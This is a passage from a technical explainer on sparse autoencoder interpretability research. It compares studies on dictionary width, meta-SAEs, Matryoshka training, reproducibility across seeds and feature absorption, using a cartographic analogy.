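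To test whether such breakdowns make sense in general, the team had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe every latent and meta-latent. For each of 1,000 latents, they then gave the model the descriptions of the latent's active meta-latents and asked it which of five latents these belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that the breakdowns carry meaning, but the test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, so a single clue such as "scientists" could often identify the right one.

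The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the remainder may be noise, and some may be specific to each latent. A network needs more than that list of features to distinguish Einstein from Paul Ehrlich, who was also a famous German scientist whose name begins with E. The result shows that wide latents share a lot of structure, but not that they are only sums of parts.

The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly worse. So, as a rough rule, a wide dictionary's latent is a sum of a few latents from a narrow one. Condition three of the map comparison requires a rule of this kind but in the opposite direction, since this one approximates the wide dictionary from the narrow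 one.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not break down further). Stitching showed that the narrower dictionaries were incomplete, and results from the meta-SAE suggested that many wide latents were not atomic. They concluded that no single width gives a canonical set, and advised researchers to try several widths for each task.

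No single width was best across the team's practical tests either. How accurately one latent could predict a property, such as the language of a text, varied irregularly with width and from one dataset to another. Wider dictionaries tended to be worse at removing one concept without disturbing others. The team remained unsure whether canonical units exist, and noted that they had studied only two language models and no very wide dictionaries.

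### Latents that recur at every larger width

Peng and colleagues reached a more favourable result. Their recovery principle predicts that the common latents of a narrow dictionary will reappear in every wider one. They tested this on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using about 90 million texts and nine widths from 512 to 131,072.

For each pair of widths, they matched as many latents as possible one to one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent persistent if it had a partner in every larger dictionary. The main series used more active latents at larger widths, so they also retrained three of the narrower dictionaries with 128 active latents, the number used at the two largest widths:

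| Width | Number of larger dictionaries | Persistent: Gemini | Persistent: Nemotron | With 128 active: Gemini | With 128 active: Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 73% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

The figure of about 70% that Peng and colleagues emphasise is for width 4,096, which has the highest share of persistent latents of the three widths. At 32,768, fewer than half of the latents persist, even though they have to recur in only two larger dictionaries. As predicted, the number of persistent latents still grows with width, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini.

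Common latents were also more likely to persist, as the principle implies. At widths of 16,384 and above, a random persistent latent was more common than a random non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The association was weaker at the smallest widths.

A compound can just pass the 0.7 threshold, so some of these matches could be compounds. Peng and colleagues also compared the texts on which latents were active, which provides a check. In the colour-and-shape example, with all nine combinations equally common, "blue" and "blue square" have a directional similarity of 0.71, but their activity has a correlation of only 0.5. When the team required a correlation of at least 0.7 in activity, 60% of Gemini latents and 66% of Nemotron latents at width 4,096 still persisted. Compounds counted as matches can therefore explain at most a modest part of the result.

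Peng and colleagues contrast this behaviour with k-means, a standard method that sorts texts into a chosen number of clusters and puts each text in exactly one. As they increased the number of clusters, cluster sizes fell across the whole range. Wider SAE dictionaries kept about as many common latents as narrower ones and added a longer tail of rare ones. The dictionaries are therefore more like a map series that keeps the cities and adds villages, while adding clusters in k-means resembles redrawing all of a country's districts to make more of them.

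Part of this contrast is arithmetic, as the team acknowledges. If every text belongs to one cluster, doubling the number of clusters halves their average size. An SAE can put the same text under many latents, so broad and narrow latents can coexist. The average frequency of a latent must still fall as the dictionary widens unless more latents are active, so the longer tail is unsurprising, but the arithmetic doesn't require the common latents to remain.

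The team also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched across collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components, which are directions chosen to capture as much variance as possible without any sparsity. This supports the claim that the dictionaries describe a common territory and not only their training text, although in many of these comparisons most latents had no match.

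### A latent that disappears and returns

The most striking of Peng and colleagues' tests concerns general latents. They gave the embedding models single words and looked for the latent that best detected words starting with A. They then checked what share of the words with various two-letter beginnings it caught:

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
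| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" have taken over most of the general latent's cases. At 131,072, the dictionary has both specific latents and a nearly complete general one. For several other letters, the general latent's coverage also fell and then recovered, a pattern that Peng and colleagues call mesoscale feature splitting.

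The dip, which a map series would not show, depends on L0, the number of latents active per text. The dictionaries of 512 and 2,048 latents had an L0 of only 32. When the team raised the narrower dictionaries to 128, the same as the widest, they no longer found the dip. They concluded that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. The repeat was less detailed than the original series, covering only five widths and skipping 2,048.

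Width alone is therefore a poor counterpart to map scale. Width is more like the length of a map's legend, and L0 is like the number of symbols that can appear on one sheet. A larger-scale map allows more symbols per square kilometre. If a mapmaker could lengthen the legend but not put more symbols on the sheet, it would make sense to invent a single symbol for "church with a cemetery". Widening a dictionary at a fixed L0 creates the same pressure to combine features.

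Raising L0 to 128 active latents kept the general latent intact, but in five of the six comparisons in the persistence table, it made the narrower dictionary's latents less likely to persist. Most narrow dictionaries therefore became less like the wide ones. Peng and colleagues take this as support for the usual practice of raising L0 along with width.

If the penalty is too weak, the feature count can also keep growing as the dictionary widens. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) examines whether counting a network's features is like measuring a coast, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. The experiment used a network of 64 neurons trained on three simple logical tasks, with dictionaries from half to sixteen times as wide as the network. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or somewhat more, the count levelled off as the dictionary widened. At 0.01 it kept growing, like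 the length of a coast, and at 10 hardly any features remained.

Peng and colleagues also tested general and specific latents on larger hierarchies: 242 word beginnings, 93 countries and continents, and 499 groups of organisms. For each category, they chose the single best latent using half the data and scored it on the rest, with a measure that penalises missed cases and false alarms. At every level, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. This contradicts the idea that wide dictionaries necessarily lose general concepts.

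For the geography test, the team embedded questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because no dictionary had a latent that reliably detected the continent from the city name alone. The test therefore shows that a wide dictionary can represent a city's continent when the input is a question about it, but not that every mention of a city activates a continent latent.

General and specific latents were also active together on ordinary text. In the widest Gemini dictionary, the team found 114,762 pairs in which a broad latent was active in most of the cases where a narrower one was. One chain runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane, and another from food to potatoes to hash browns. The team picked these chains as clear examples, so they may not be typical.

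### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they count different things. Leask and colleagues count the latents in the wider dictionary that have a counterpart in the narrower one, while Peng and colleagues count the latents in the narrower dictionary that recur in wider ones. Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 latents and one of 2,000 have 700 in common. Then 70% of the narrow dictionary's latents recur in the wide one, but 65% of the wide dictionary's latents have no counterpart in the narrow one. If the recovery principle holds, narrow dictionaries should be incomplete.

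The main disagreement is over whether latents in wide dictionaries are atomic. Peng and colleagues expect compounds to break up into atoms once both width and L0, the number of active latents, are large enough. They found that the median cosine similarity between the latents that best detected the beginnings of words starting with A fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, so the shared direction had almost disappeared. But L0 also doubled, from 64 to 128, so the comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of L0.

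On this view, the GPT-2 dictionary that the meta-SAE decomposed was full of compounds because only about 42 of its latents were active at a time. Lack of width is a less obvious explanation, because that dictionary has 64 latents for each dimension of the activations, while Peng and colleagues' widest dictionaries have 43 for Gemini and 32 for Nemotron. But this ratio may not be the right measure, because in their theory the required width depends on the number of atoms, which nobody knows.

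The models also differ. An embedding model produces one list of numbers for a whole text, whereas GPT-2 at layer 8 has a separate list for each token and is partway through predicting the next token. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested activations like GPT-2's.

Results may differ in other networks. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that in the early layers of a network trained on molecules, more than 80% of a smaller dictionary's latents recurred in a larger one with a similarity above 0.9. This threshold is much stricter than 0.7, but the finding covers only early layers, where a network may represent simpler things.

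The same similarity threshold can mean different things in different models. When Leask and colleagues repeated stitching on two Gemma Scope dictionaries, adding latents stopped helping at a similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.7 in GPT-2. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 to its nearest relative would count as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma, so the shares of latents that "match" cannot be compared directly between models.

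The 70% result is good evidence that many directions in these embedding models do not depend on the exact width, but weaker evidence that the same is true of language models' internal activations, where researchers use SAEs most. A direct test would be to train wide GPT-2 dictionaries with a much higher L0 and see whether a meta-SAE still explains about 55% of the variance. If the figure fell sharply, the compounds that Leask and colleagues found would look like a result of their sparsity setting. If it did not, that would be evidence against the atomic theory for language models.

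### Training the scales together

Researchers can also build the missing link between widths into the training. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues train several dictionaries inside one another, like the Russian dolls of the title. The latents have a fixed order. The first 2,048 must rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own, the first 6,144 must do so too, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up the errors for all the nested widths $m$:

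$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{m} \Big\| x - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2$$

together with limits on activity and a term that revives dead latents.

The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Its activation was $s + t$, where $s$ is the direction for an initial S. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent, λ is 0.1, and the penalty applies at both widths, as in the version the team used for artificial data. If that latent is active on "short", the inner dictionary has an error of 1 and a penalty of 0.1, for a loss of 1.1. If the latent is inactive, the error is 2 and there is no penalty. Absorption would still lower the full dictionary's loss by 0.059, but it would now raise the inner dictionary's loss by 0.9.

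The effect appears on real text in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate latents for the names, but its general latent still responded to them too.

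The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries. The standard SAEs used for comparison had the same width and the same average number of active latents, 40 in these figures:

| | Matryoshka | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka dictionary reconstructed activations slightly less well than a standard one and took about 50% longer to train, but at higher L0 the language model predicted text about equally well from either type of reconstruction. Matryoshka dictionaries were also better at isolating single concepts. As width increased from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, most of their scores held steady or improved, while scores for the standard designs often got worse.

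The method also seems to reduce compounds. In a separate comparison, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the directions of the largest Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 55% for a standard one. On models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which board properties to look for, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for Matryoshka dictionaries, which did somewhat worse at high L0.

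The innermost level of a nested dictionary is itself a narrow dictionary, so its latents also mix correlated features, as the "pet" latent leaned towards "dog". *Feature Hedging* argues that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase this mixing. Multiplying the loss weight by about 0.75 at each step inward gave better results on several tests than either the standard Matryoshka loss or an ordinary SAE. Training a dictionary therefore involves a compromise familiar to cartographers, between leaving gaps in a general symbol and moving it slightly out of place.

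Of the designs discussed here, Matryoshka SAEs come closest to meeting the condition of known rules between scales. The rule is selection. Every latent in the dictionary of 2,048 appears unchanged in the dictionary of 65,536, so a reader can trace it from one width to the next. But the researcher imposes this rule and chooses the nested widths. Bussmann and colleagues found that using three levels instead of five improved predictions but increased absorption. They also found that using ten reduced absorption slightly but made predictions clearly worse and latents less interpretable.

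The nesting also guarantees agreement only within a single trained SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the general latents may differ at another sparsity level or in another training run.

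## Repeating the training with a different seed

If two teams drew a 1:25,000 map of one valley from the same survey and under the same rules, their maps would agree except for a few judgement calls. The equivalent test for dictionaries is to train two of the same width on the same activations and change only the seed, the number that fixes an SAE's random starting weights. Because both dictionaries have the same scale, any differences between them come from the starting weights, which have nothing to do with the network under study. Large differences would mean that the dictionaries fail the condition of one projection.

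### Shared latents and orphans

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one block of the network, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

The latents in a dictionary have no fixed order, so the team had to pair them up before comparing them. They used an algorithm that gave each latent exactly one partner in the other dictionary and maximized the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the directions that the latents add and once on the encoder weights that determine when the latents are active. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents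 trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Paulo and Belrose call the remaining latents orphans. After training seven more dictionaries on Pythia, they found that about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many orphans are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where the latent would be active. The latent had a similarity of only 0.10 to its assigned partner in the other dictionary. A single training run therefore misses latents that are as interpretable as the ones it finds.

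A defender of the map comparison can explain such cases by selection. Two cartographers with room for 100 of 400 equally small villages may choose different ones, and both maps will be accurate. The rarest latents were the least likely to recur, which supports this explanation, though some frequent ones were orphans too. It is harder to explain why the curve levels off. If every run drew its latents from one finite list, enough runs would eventually produce a counterpart for each. But nine runs may be too few to distinguish a permanent floor from a very long list.

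Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a universal list of the features the model uses. This claim, like the view of Williams and colleagues, is weaker than the one the map comparison implies.

### Ninety-six dictionaries of one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained enough dictionaries to give each latent its own score. They used 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on each token, and a billion training tokens. The order of the data was again the same for every run. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar direction:

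$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

Here $d_j^{(s)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in dictionary $s$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average score was about 0.75. The team called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries (91 or more) and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% (four or fewer). By this standard, 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Elsewhere the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and width, so the figures are approximate.

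More training did not remove the unstable latents. Their share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The effect of width varied. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlapped less. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 8% to 5% in layer 7 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the unstable share rose from 0.5% to 2%, and the stable share fell from 68% to 51%.

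Both teams did find that dictionaries agree less when more latents are active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an extreme case in which, after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 active, and almost none with 256 active. The usual practice is to raise L0 as the dictionary widens, but in language models a higher L0 seems to make the dictionary depend more on the seed.

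### Why 30% and 52% measure different things

Paulo and Belrose's 30% for Llama is the share of one dictionary's latents that recur in one other dictionary, while Gerasimov and colleagues' 52% for GPT-2 is the share that recur in nearly all the others. These measures can differ even for the same set of dictionaries. Suppose half of a dictionary's latents recur in all the other runs and each of the rest recurs in half of them. Any two dictionaries then share about 75% of their latents, but only 50% are stable.

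The 30% therefore corresponds to the average score of 0.75 from GPT-2, which makes the gap between the two studies larger. Part of the gap comes from Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, which required the encoder weights to match as well as the directions. Pairing latents one to one makes little difference, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matched latents when they tried it.

The two teams also used different models and widths, but both studied Pythia 160M with 32,768 latents. In layer 7 of that model, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of latents were stable, meaning that each recurred in at least 95% of the other runs. On average, then, at least 54% of the latents in one dictionary must have a match in another, whereas Paulo and Belrose found 42%. Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule may explain the difference, but the teams also trained on different activations.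 Paulo and Belrose used the output of a single block, while Gerasimov and colleagues used the running total to which all the blocks contribute.

Neither count shows that matching latents do the same thing in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing this by removing each latent of a matched pair and comparing the effects on the network's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

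### How much the unstable latents matter

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the importance of unstable latents by switching them off. In each trial they switched off either a random set of stable latents or a random set of unstable ones four times as large. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the larger number of unstable latents more than offset their lower frequency. Switching off the unstable latents barely worsened the reconstruction, and GPT-2's predictions became only slightly worse when the team put that reconstruction back into the model. Switching off the smaller set of stable latents did much more harm to both.

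A language model also described the two groups differently. It described 39% of the unstable latents in terms of a "substring", compared with 11% of the stable ones, and used the word "phrase" for 4% of the unstable latents and 32% of the stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tor", while a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. In a test with 100 latents, GPT-5 identified the correct group 88% of the time from these descriptions alone.

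*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in its GPT-2 experiments, 47 of the 50 most important latents failed to recur across seeds, and removing a single latent could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 17%. This is the opposite of the pattern in the evidence above, from which a defender of the map comparison could treat the unstable latents as minor details that different cartographers fill in differently.

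The paper traces this to massive activations, which are values on a few tokens that are far larger than the rest. These lie mostly along one direction, and each SAE covers that direction with a different set of latents. Both results can be right if the teams prepared their activations differently. The SAEs in this study explained 99.6% of the variance, compared with 89% for Gerasimov and colleagues, which suggests that massive activations dominated one measurement and not the other. Either way, another run may not find a latent even if it is important to the reconstruction.

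### The same test on an untrained network

Seeds could agree simply because SAE training tends to produce the same latents whatever it is applied to. Gerasimov and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share fell sharply and most latents were unstable, across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Many of the latents still had plausible labels, so the labels alone would not have revealed the problem.

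This control is good evidence that the dictionaries meet the condition of describing one territory. The text, architecture and SAE settings were the same in both cases, so the agreement between dictionaries of the trained GPT-2 must depend on what the network had learned.

A stable latent isn't necessarily a feature. The training loss favours compounds and absorption whatever the seed, so these faults can recur in every run, just as every map on Mercator's projection makes Greenland too large. Comparing seeds exposes artifacts that come from the starting weights, but not those the loss produces every time.

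### Different grids over the same ground

Unstable latents may still have something in common as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise one dictionary's unstable latents from their directions, and it worked almost as well on a dictionary trained with another seed. They also compared the subspaces of the activation space that the unstable latents span in different runs. The main directions of one run's subspace accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for its own. The seed therefore changes the individual latents much more than the subspace they span.

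That region is large, however, so knowing it only slightly narrows down where an unstable latent will point. By a measure that gives less weight to directions the latents hardly use, the unstable latents spanned roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents.

To see how this could arise, the team built artificial 32-dimensional activations by adding eight of 100 known directions at a time. Eighty of the directions were random, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 random directions almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance score of only about 0.25, and the latents matched them poorly. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition for a unique description fails there.

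The learned latents must have differed by more than a rotation within the plane, though. With four evenly spaced latents, every direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of a latent, a cosine similarity of at least 0.71. If each SAE had spread even a few latents around the plane, almost all the directions should have had a match at 0.7. Training presumably also mixed in directions from outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model has this origin.

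A defender can reply that unstable latents are like different coordinate grids over the same ground. One map of a Swiss valley might use the national grid and another might use latitude and longitude, and both would be correct even though they share no grid lines. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks trained to solve the equations of physics, interprets its results this way. The latents it matched across seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, and it describes the dictionaries as "different but equally valid decompositions of the same latent space".

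Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) disagree in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, writing that two SAEs proposing different mechanisms for the same model "surely cannot both be correct". Their objection is fair if each dictionary is supposed to list the network's own units, but too strong if each is only a partial list, since two maps can show different villages and both be accurate.

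The grid reply fits the evidence about subspaces and the example of latents that can turn freely around a circle. But researchers treat latents as real objects, which nobody does with the grid lines on a map. They label a latent "words beginning with Tor", infer that the network represents this property, and may switch the latent off to remove it. If the latent is like a grid line, the label describes coordinates that happened to result from one training run. If we accept the reply, we can therefore still claim that a dictionary describes a real region of the activations, but not that each unstable latent stands for something in that region.

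Map grids also come with a formula for converting positions between them. A similar formula for dictionaries would have to predict which latents are active in one training run from those active in another. Nelson and colleagues measured how well this activity agrees for two TopK dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M, each with 40 latents active on each token. Matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but the reported overlap in activity implies that only about 23 of the 40 active latents were the same in both dictionaries.

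They also prove that latent activity can vary even when the dictionary is perfectly stable. For example, two SAEs that shared the nine compounds of colour and shape could still describe the same activation with different latents, because different pairs of compounds can have the same sum. Finding the same subspace in every run is therefore not enough to give a known conversion between runs.

### What agreement costs

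Some SAE designs agree much more between seeds, usually at the cost of a worse reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 72% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
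| TopK | 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

HierarchicalTopK requires one dictionary to work at several values of $k$. The ReLU dictionary has almost no unstable latents but leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, about one and a half times as much as TopK. JumpReLU has a better tradeoff, since it removes about two thirds of the unstable latents and loses less than one percentage point of explained variance.

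Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU dictionaries more consistent than TopK ones. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that Song and colleagues found the reverse in 2025, and that differences in the number of dead latents may explain part of the disagreement.

Training runs that share a starting point can overstate how well dictionaries agree. Archetypal SAEs require each direction to be a weighted average of typical activations, found by clustering the activations. The method's inventors reported very stable dictionaries, but all their runs began with the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. Their agreement was like that of two prints from the same map plate, which don't amount to two surveys. When Brzozowski and Chung gave each run a random start, the average distance between two archetypal dictionaries after training was about 0.35,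 compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity to the nearest latent. The Gemma Scope dictionaries may have a similar problem, because Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that all of those dictionaries began with the same seed.

### Making dictionaries more reproducible

Other methods change the training so that independent runs have less freedom to differ. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. In a very small language model, the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed all but about 1,700 of the 16,384 latents, so the number that recurred rose from at most about 330 to only about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller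 dictionary, and that training one with 1,500 latents might give similar results.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) constrain each latent's encoder weights $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ so that $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. Adding one unit of a latent's direction to the activation then always raises the encoder's raw output for that latent by one. In ordinary SAEs, many latents have a product near zero, and these tend to be hard to interpret. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, the constraint improved both reconstruction and agreement between seeds, and left almost no dead latents. If this holds for larger models, some of the usual disagreement between seeds is a defect of training and has no bearing on whether the network has units of its own.

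Wang and colleagues' ordered SAEs extend the Matryoshka idea by giving every latent its own rank. On Gemma 2 2B, two dictionaries trained with different seeds had their latents in much the same order, with a rank correlation approaching 0.8 (1 would be identical order). The early latents agreed well between runs, but the later ones agreed less than in a Matryoshka SAE, and average agreement over the whole dictionary was also lower. Wang and colleagues warn that a badly chosen order could suppress equally valid alternatives. The dictionaries would then agree because of an imposed convention, just as Swiss maps all count their coordinates from Berne by convention.

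Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and activity, apart from the order and sign of the latents. To get closer to this, they allowed latents to have negative activity, penalised directions that are active together but far from perpendicular, and let the encoder refine its output in several steps. On artificial data with random true directions, the three changes together raised the average similarity of matched directions between runs from 0.61 to 0.999.

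On Pythia 160M, the same combination gave the lowest reconstruction error of the designs tested, but its similarity across seeds was 0.80, slightly below the 0.81 of an ordinary TopK SAE. Allowing negative activity without the other two changes gave the highest similarity, 0.87. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the best solution during training. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial ones, are not sums of a fixed list of directions.

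Researchers can also leave the training unchanged and combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But during that training, some of the chosen latents drifted towards directions that other runs seldom find, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

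## Tests against known answers and random networks

Researchers can catch artifacts that recur with every seed if they know the right answer in advance, either because they made the data or because the property is easy to check. They can also apply an SAE to a network with random weights and see whether the usual quality scores drop.

### Checking latents against the alphabet

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption using the first letters of words. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations recorded at the new words, holding back a fifth of the words for testing. For each letter, they found the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe.

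No dictionary did as well as the probes. When L0 was low, a letter's latent was active mostly on the right words, but it was inactive on many of them. When L0 was high, it was active on more of the right words but also on many wrong ones.

A missed word may be the result of a dictionary splitting the letter between latents, rather than of absorption. In one dictionary, one latent responded to a lowercase "l" and another to a capital "L". Such a split does little harm, since it is easy to see how the two latents are related. The team therefore looked for splits first, by training a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an extra latent as part of the split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score penalises both misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The second latent for L raised the score by about 0.08.

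The team then looked at words that the probe classified correctly but on which every latent in the letter's group was inactive. For each word, they estimated how much switching off each active latent would reduce the model's preference for the right letter over the average wrong one. They counted the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeded every other's by at least 1 and that latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. On "short", the absorbing latent had an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

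This rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope dictionaries and some they trained on two other language models. For scale, the standard dictionary in the Matryoshka comparison had a rate of 0.49.

The measure probably understates the problem. It ignores words where several latents share the absorbed direction and words where the general latent is weakly active instead of inactive. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers. By then, the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so switching off latents on the word itself has little effect.

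The team confirmed the cause by training an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the first absorbed the second, but the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

### Silent exceptions and omissions

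These exceptions differ from the omissions that every map has because they can mislead the user. A map at 1:300,000 shows no farm tracks, so nobody takes a blank area to mean that there are none. The "starts with S" latent is active on most words that start with S, so when it is inactive on a word, that looks like evidence that the word starts with another letter, even if it starts with S.

A map with the same fault would mark churches with crosses but leave the cross off any church that also had a tourist symbol. Someone who checked every cross would find a church at each one and conclude that the crosses were reliable.

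The exceptions matter when researchers use latents to change what a model does. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma give the wrong first letter by setting the right letter's latent to zero and another letter's latent to its usual level. With the best dictionaries, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would explain at least some of these failures, since zeroing the S latent cannot remove an S that the "short" latent supplies. Latents from the narrower dictionaries worked better. Chanin and colleagues warn that a latent for deceptive behaviour could have similar gaps, which would be much harder to notice than a missing first letter.

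### Too few active latents

The absorption tests suggest that L0 matters as well as width. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) examined what happens when a dictionary's L0 differs from the number of features actually active. Their smallest test used five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated.

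With an L0 of 2, the SAE found all five features. The team then started another SAE at the five correct features and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from them. The latents for the four unrelated features each took on some of the direction of the fifth feature, which tended to occur with them, but none of each other's directions. When the team made the fifth feature unusually rare alongside the other four, each of those latents took on a negative amount of its direction instead.

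Mixing lowers the error for the same reason that the "pet" latent leaned towards "dog", although the limit here is on how many latents can be active at once rather than how many the dictionary has. When half the pets are dogs and only one latent can be active, mixing reduces the average error on pets from 0.5 to 0.19.

The team repeated the test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. Yet this mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary when limited to five latents at a time. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error at equal L0 would therefore reject the true dictionary.

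Starting from a good dictionary doesn't help when L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that small changes away from the true dictionary can then lower the error. The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. An SAE whose L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 found the right features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Some of these errors resemble displacement on a map, since a tilted latent still roughly indicates a real feature. The negative mixtures are harder to defend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter, which gives no information about French poetry. Also, a cartographer can draw an accurate map at any of the usual scales, but in these tests every latent was wrong when L0 was below the true value.

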